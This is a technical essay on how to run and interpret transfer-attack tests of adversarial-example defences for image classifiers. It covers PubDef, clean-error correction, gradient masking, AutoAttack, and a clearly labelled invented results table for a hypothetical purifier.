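The most successful attack on PubDef was NI-Admix-TI-DIM, a close relative of SI-NI-TI-DIM, using examples made on a ResNet-50. PubDef had trained only on PGD examples from three models, and it kept 70.6% accuracy against those. Unfamiliar attacks and surrogates lowered its accuracy by 7.6 points, a modest loss given how many were tried.

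The comparison with adversarial training is probably less fair than it looks. The baseline is a public ResNet-50 from RobustBench whose accuracy under AutoAttack is 34.96%, almost the same as its 36.2% here. In *RobustBlack*, no transfer attack reduced a robust network's accuracy nearly as much as AutoAttack did. Most likely, the baseline or something very close to it was among the 24 surrogates, which would make the attack on it effectively white-box. That situation is realistic for someone who deploys a public model unchanged, but the result is weak evidence about a private network with the same kind of training.

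PubDef's protection is also narrow. PGD with full access to the model reduced its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack with 1,000 queries reduced it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs, an existing defence against query attacks, raised PubDef's accuracy against Square to 79.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%.

PubDef doesn't seem to have been tested independently, so its resistance to newer transfer attacks is uncertain. Sitawarin and colleagues found that attacks on four surrogates together were no stronger than attacks on the best single surrogate, but later work used up to 64 surrogates. They also found that leaving the L2 or the corruption-trained source model out of PubDef's training lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 or 31.7 points, respectively, so a kind of surrogate that none of its source-model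 groups covers might be equally damaging. A surrogate fine-tuned like the one in DRA would be a good one to test. PubDef's threat model excludes attackers who train their own surrogates, but Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could do so.

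## Running the test and judging what it proves

A transfer test can contradict a defence's claim but can't confirm it. How much a result means depends on what the tester fixed before the first attack and how they count successes afterwards.

### Stating the claim and fixing the images

The tester first writes down the defence's claim with all its limits. The claim might be that an attacker will fool the model on fewer than 5% of the pictures it normally gets right, provided the attacker has public ImageNet networks but not this one, submits each picture once and changes no pixel value by more than 4. Without such a claim, the tester can't judge whether a success rate of 12% is good or bad for the defence.

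Much of this threat model concerns what the attacker knows about the defence, such as which classifier sits behind a purifier or whether the system shrinks every picture to 224 pixels. Djilani and colleagues cite work in which attacks designed without accounting for the target's preprocessing were about seven times less effective, while attacks designed to account for it easily overcame the same defences. *FlowPure* (2025), which proposes a purifier, reports results both for an attacker who ignores the purifier and for one with full access to it.

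Judging a model requires tests at more than one budget, because accuracy can fall sharply as the budget grows. In tests by Awad and colleagues, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 kept 48.0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 1 and 8.1% at a budget of 5. *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement* (2021) compares its defence with two others at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16. If that is too much work, budgets of 4, 8 and 16 allow comparison with both RobustBench and most transfer papers.

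The tester should also choose the images before seeing any results. With n images and a success rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack fools 10% of the images, the 95% margin of error is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 images and 5.9 points for 100. Testing two attacks on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because the tester can count the images that only one of them fooled.

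Attack programs work with fractional pixel values, but a real attacker normally submits an image file. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving adversarial examples in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them. PNG is safer because it only requires rounding to whole grey levels, which can't move a pixel past a whole-number budget if the original pixel values are whole numbers too. JPG compression changes the image further, so it may exceed the budget and remove part of the perturbation.

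### Measuring clean error and correcting for it

The clean error is the share of unmodified images that a model misclassifies. The tester measures it with the defence active, using images resized and saved in the same way as the attacked ones. Clean error can differ greatly between defences. In *CAAD 2018* (2018), five existing models misclassified 1.7% to 3.5% of 1,000 competition images, while two new defences misclassified 10.7% and 22.2%. An attack that left the images unchanged would therefore have had an apparent success rate of 22.2% against the second new defence.

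Papers count attack successes in at least three ways. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 clean images right, and an attack makes it misclassify 12 of those 60. Among the other 40, the attack changes 10 wrong answers to different wrong answers and corrects 2.

| What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer after the attack | 50% |
| Any change of answer | 24% |
| A right answer that became wrong | 20% |

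Wang and colleagues use the first definition, and Djilani and colleagues use the second. The third describes the attack's effect best, and a tester can apply it by keeping only the images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. However, the tester should measure clean error on the full set, because filtering hides the accuracy lost by adding a defence.

If a paper gives only the first kind of rate, r, and the clean error, e, a reader can estimate the third:

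$$c = \frac{r - e}{1 - e}$$

This assumes that images the model already got wrong stay wrong, which is nearly but not exactly true.

The correction matters a great deal for the adversarially trained network in the 2026 benchmark. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and TI "succeed" on 39.7%, 40.6% and 41.7% of images, so the network looks easy to fool. The tables with these rates have no row for unmodified images, but the benchmark cites *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) as the source of the network. That paper's adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a clean error on ImageNet's validation images of 39.10% if trained at a budget of 2, and 44.55% if trained at a budget of 4. The first figure fits better, since the weakest attacks in the benchmark score just over 39% and an attack should rarely lower the error.

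| Attack | Reported rate | Points added to a 39.1% clean error | Correct images fooled | Correct images fooled if the clean error were 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 0.6 | 1.0% | 13.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 1.5 | 2.5% | 15.1% |
| TI | 41.7% | 2.6 | 4.3% | 16.7% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 21.8 | 35.8% | 44.1% |

By this estimate, ordinary error accounts for nearly all of the first three rates. MI-FGSM causes errors on about one in forty of the images that the network would otherwise have classified correctly.

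The last column is there because the 39.1% comes from other images. I-FGSM fooled the defence HGD on only 5.9% of the benchmark's 1,000 images, so HGD's clean error on them can hardly be much higher. These images are therefore probably easier than the validation set, and the adversarially trained network may also do better on them. *RobustBlack* reports a rate of 11.2% for MI-FGSM at the same budget on another robust ResNet-50, which also suggests this. On the other hand, several different weak attacks all score within a point of each other, as one would expect if they hardly affected the network. Running the network once on the unmodified images would settle the question.

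The differences between attacks don't depend on the clean error. Compared with I-FGSM, TI fooled the network on 20 more of the 1,000 images and MI-FGSM on 9 more. These gains are small, whereas OPS has a large lead under either assumption. The correction also affects the benchmark's overall averages, because a clean error of 39.1% on one of thirteen models adds 3 points to every attack's average.

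*NatADiff* (2025) includes a row for clean images, so its figures allow a fuller correction. PGD examples computed on a ResNet-50 have an average success rate of 17.6% over nine models, including the surrogate itself at 99.4%. The other eight average 7.3%, but they also misclassify 5.7% of the clean images, so the attack adds 1.6 points. One vision transformer had an error of 10.5% under attack, slightly below its clean error of 10.9%, so attacks occasionally correct a model's mistakes.

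### Running the attacks

The next step is to check the attack on its surrogates and on an undefended network that is not among them. *CAAD 2018* used NASNet, a strong ordinary classifier of the time, for this purpose. After that, each run answers a different question:

| Run | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|
| Random noise at the full budget | How much of the damage any noise would do |
| I-FGSM | The rate that the four additions should improve on |
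| MI-FGSM, then DIM, TI and SIM, each with momentum | Which kind of perturbation gets past the defence, and whether each addition works |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM with several ordinary surrogates | How the defence does against the full combination |
| The same with adversarially trained surrogates, with and without DIM and TI | Whether the defence resists only attacks from ordinary networks |
| A recent strong attack, such as OPS or DRA | Whether low rates are due to older attacks |

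Running the single methods before the combination makes faults easier to find. For example, if TI alone beats MI-FGSM but adding it to the combination lowers the success rate, the program may be smoothing the gradient at the wrong point.

A defence with random steps gives different answers on different runs, so the tester should submit every image several times, including the clean ones. The average over runs is the success rate for an attacker with one attempt per image. An attacker who can resubmit does better. If an image fools the defence with probability q each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

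$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10% for every image, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed on about 65% of images. If the defence instead always fails on the same tenth of the images and never on the rest, ten attempts still succeed on only 10%. The average success rate per attempt is 10% in both cases, so the tester should also report the success rate over ten attempts.

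Repeats can be slow. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* (2025) reports that DiffPure took more than 150 times as long as NRP. Running the repeats on a few hundred images is a reasonable compromise.

The report should give a rate for each target alongside its clean error, not just an average. It should name the surrogates' weights as well as their architectures. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a common PyTorch library, were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so "ResNet-50" alone no longer identifies a surrogate. They also recommend reporting how much computation the attacks require.

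### Why a high rate proves more than a low one

If an adversarial image stays within the budget and the model misclassifies it, the model is not robust on that image. Anyone can check both conditions, regardless of how the attacker found the image or whether the theory behind the attack is right. A high corrected rate therefore refutes a claim of robustness at that budget and at any larger one, because a larger budget also allows the same images. It doesn't refute a claim about smaller budgets.

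A low rate is much weaker evidence. The worst-case error counts every image that has a successful perturbation within the budget, and an attack finds only some of those images. The measured error is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. It applies only to the surrogates, methods and settings tested, and a different surrogate may cause far more errors.

Testing on more images measures an attack's success rate more precisely, but it can still leave a tester knowing almost nothing about stronger attacks. If an attack fools the classifier on none of 1,000 suitable images, its true success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the attack tested.

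The results for DiffPure in *ADBM* (2024) illustrate the risk. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's accuracy was 92.51% on clean images and 90.16% under a transfer attack. It also stayed above 90% under each of three attacks that query the target. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, an adaptive attack cut its accuracy from 77.3% to 22.2%. The datasets differ, so the two results don't measure exactly how much the transfer test missed, but the CIFAR-10 figures alone would have given no reason to expect the ImageNet-100 result.

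### When transferred images beat a white-box attack

An attacker with full access to a model can also compute examples on other networks and submit them, as a transfer attacker does, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as successful as the best transfer attack at the same budget. If a paper's transfer attack does better than its white-box attack, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples.

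Gradient masking is a common reason a defence looks stronger than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of it: steps with no useful derivative, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode as they pass back through a very deep or iterative defence. Seven of the nine defences it examined from a 2018 conference relied on these effects, and its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

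If a defence includes a step without a useful derivative, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence forwards but replaces that step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. A purifier is meant to return nearly the same picture, so the simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged. For random defences, the attacker averages gradients over many runs, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). For vanishing or exploding gradients, the attacker can often rewrite the optimisation problem to avoid the long chain of steps.

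That paper lists several warning signs: transfer attacks beat white-box attacks, single-step attacks beat iterative ones, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks don't, and a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Carlini and colleagues (2019) recommend similar checks in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. One check is to run a white-box attack with a budget of 128. That budget is enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the model's accuracy stays well above chance, the attack is not working properly.

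Other possible explanations besides masking are that the white-box attack had too few steps, a smaller budget or a bug, or that the two rates come from different images. The tester should rule these out and then count the images on which only the transfer attack succeeded. Even a few dozen such images are a reason to distrust the white-box result.

Beating a transfer attack with a white-box attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust. The white-box attack may still find only a fraction of the adversarial examples, especially if the transfer attack was weak.

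Wong and colleagues show that a defence can fail badly without any sign in its clean accuracy. They adversarially trained two CIFAR-10 networks with single FGSM steps at a budget of 8. For the first network, each step started from the original image, and for the second, from a random point within the budget. Their clean accuracy was almost the same, at 85.18% and 85.32%, but under PGD the first network's accuracy was 0.00% and the second's was 44.01%. A tester who attacked the first network only with the single-step FGSM used in its training would probably have thought it robust.

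### What AutoAttack and adaptive attacks add

With AutoAttack, the tester runs a fixed set of attacks instead of choosing a white-box attack. The set contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square, which needs no gradients. The tester sets no parameters, so poorly chosen ones can't make a defence look good. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack gave stricter results than the original publications for almost every defence in a large study.

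A strong transfer attack can't replace a strong attack with full access to the model, nor can the second replace the first. Awad and colleagues chose MIG because it transfers well, but with full access it reduced their adversarially trained DenseNet-121 to only 16.6% accuracy at a budget of 5, whereas PGD reduced it to 8.1%. AutoAttack transferred poorly in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

AutoAttack works best on defences that don't obstruct gradients. Under RobustBench's rules, models should have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation loop when classifying. Its project page cites Carlini and colleagues for the view that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they have a provable guarantee. Most diffusion-based purifiers break the rules because they add random noise.

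AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even within the rules. One network on the RobustBench leaderboard, which filters its internal signals with the MeanSparse operator, has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would rank it first. An attack that used BPDA to get round the operator lowered the figure to 73.10%, which ranks it second. The difference is small, but the leaderboard had not marked the AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable.

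In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for the part that a particular defence depends on and designs a loss or a gradient to defeat it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences this way, although the defences' own papers had tried to include adaptive attacks. A paper that calls its evaluation adaptive therefore also needs to say which part of the defence the attack targeted and how.

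According to the RobustBench documentation, adaptive evaluations are very useful but time-consuming and hard to standardise, so results from different papers are difficult to compare. A sensible order is transfer tests first, then AutoAttack where it applies, and then an adaptive attack aimed at whatever seems to stop the first two.

### The case for keeping transfer tests

White-box attacks are stronger in principle, but they don't make transfer tests redundant. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to AutoAttack is a good guide to robustness against black-box attacks. This is convincing for adversarially trained networks, which were most of what they tested, but it doesn't hold for defences in general. PubDef withstands most transfer attacks but has no robustness to PGD with full access, so a white-box test alone would miss this protection.

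Transfer attacks are also a realistic threat. Many owners of deployed models keep the parameters secret and limit or monitor queries, but they can't stop an attacker from downloading public networks. For them, the white-box error is a worst case that may never arise, and the transfer error is closer to what an outsider could achieve today. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how good the surrogates are, and it falls if the parameters leak or the defence's design becomes public.

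The tests also take little compute and give an independent check on white-box results. But these reasons don't justify using a transfer test as the only evidence for a claim of white-box robustness.

### Errors to look for in a paper

Most of these errors make a defence look stronger than it is, but the first usually makes an attack look stronger instead.

- A target is also a surrogate, or shares its classifier with one. Readers should recompute the average without it.
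- The paper compares rates at different budgets. A defence that fails at 16 may still do what it claims at 4, and resistance at 4 says little about 16.
- The attack uses a single surrogate, or only ordinary convolutional ones. A low rate may then show only that the defence differs from them.
- The baselines are weak. A defence paper that tests only FGSM and MI-FGSM leaves out attacks that are years old and much stronger. An attack paper can make the opposite choice and compare a method that transforms the input only with attacks that change the gradient step, which Wang and colleagues consider unfair.
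- The attack takes too few steps. Ten may be enough for an untargeted transfer attack, but not for a targeted one or for PGD on a robust model. A useful check is whether more effort changes the result. When Wong and colleagues raised the number of random restarts in their PGD attack from one to ten, accuracy fell only from 43.46% to 43.43%, so more restarts would probably have found little.
- The preprocessing doesn't match. The attack may use a different image size, pixel range or cropping from the target. If this also affects clean images, the clean error will reveal it. If only the attacked images go through an extra resize, the defence gets credit for what the resize removed.
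- A competing defence runs outside the conditions it was built for. *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation* reports poor results for DiffPure on CIFAR-100, but explains that it had to use a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 because no CIFAR-100 version was available. That result says little about DiffPure itself.

### Reading an invented results table

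This example and all its figures are invented. Defence X is a purifier that adds random noise to a picture, cleans it and passes it to a public ResNet-50. Its paper reports that at a budget of 16, white-box attacks succeed on 20.8% of images and transfer attacks on 16.4%. The first four rows of the table come from the paper, and the other five from an independent tester. Each rate is the percentage of the same 1,000 images that are misclassified, and the rates for Defence X are averages over ten runs. The last column applies the clean-error correction.

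| Images submitted | Budget | ResNet-50 alone | Defence X | Correct images fooled, Defence X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 4.0% | 12.0% | none |
| Random noise | 16 | 5.0% | 12.9% | 1% |
| PGD with full access, ten steps | 16 | 100.0% | 20.8% | 10% |
| MI-FGSM from Inception-v3 | 16 | 52.0% | 16.4% | 5% |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM from Inception-v3 | 16 | 82.0% | 38.4% | 30% |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM from four other networks | 16 | 97.0% | 64.8% | 60% |
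| The same, with ResNet-50 as a fifth surrogate | 16 | 99.9% | 82.4% | 80% |
| SI-NI-TI-DIM from the four other networks | 4 | 45.0% | 18.2% | 7% |
| BPDA and EOT with full access | 4 | 100.0% | 91.2% | 90% |

The clean row shows that the defence triples the error on unattacked images, from 4% to 12%, so most of the 16.4% in the paper's headline is error that occurs without an attack. After correcting for this, MI-FGSM fools only 5% of the images that the defence would otherwise get right, so at this point the defence looks even better than it does in its paper.

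Random noise at the full budget adds less than one point, so any damage shown below comes from the attacks and not from general image degradation.

PGD with full access fools the undefended network every time, but it succeeds on only 10% of correctly classified images when the purifier is in place. A rate that low at a budget of 16 should make a reader suspicious. Nothing else in the paper's four rows contradicts it, though, because the white-box attack beats the transfer attack, as it should.

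The test in the MI-FGSM row was run fairly, and the 52.0% on the undefended ResNet-50 suggests that the attack works properly. But the test is weak because the paper used only one ordinary surrogate and one method from 2017.

The full combination raises the rate on Defence X to 38.4% with the same surrogate, well above the white-box rate of 20.8%, and to 64.8% with four surrogates. PGD must therefore have missed adversarial examples for at least 44% of the images, so the paper's white-box result is not evidence of robustness. The purifier's noise and many steps probably mask the gradient. The paper's weak transfer test did not reveal this because a transfer attack can expose masking only if it succeeds often enough.

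Adding ResNet-50 to the surrogates raises the rate to 82.4%. The report should include this row but not average it with the one above, because the attacker now has the classifier that Defence X uses. If that classifier is named in the published paper, this row is the more realistic of the two.

At a budget of 4, the transferred images fool the defended network on 7% of the images it classifies correctly, or about 62 of 880. This rate is low partly because the attack is weak at this budget. Even against the undefended network it succeeded on only 45.0%, much less than at larger budgets. The low rate is therefore not enough to show that the defence is sound at small budgets.

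The last row shows how much that test missed. An attacker with full access, who approximates the purifier's gradient and averages over its random noise, fools the model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly, at a budget of 4. The altered images also fall within a budget of 16, so the white-box claim fails there too.

The test shows only that an attacker who has just these four networks, submits each picture once and keeps to a budget of 4 fools about one in fourteen of the pictures that Defence X would otherwise get right. The tester has not yet tried another purifier as a surrogate. That should be the next run, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transfer well between purifiers at that budget.
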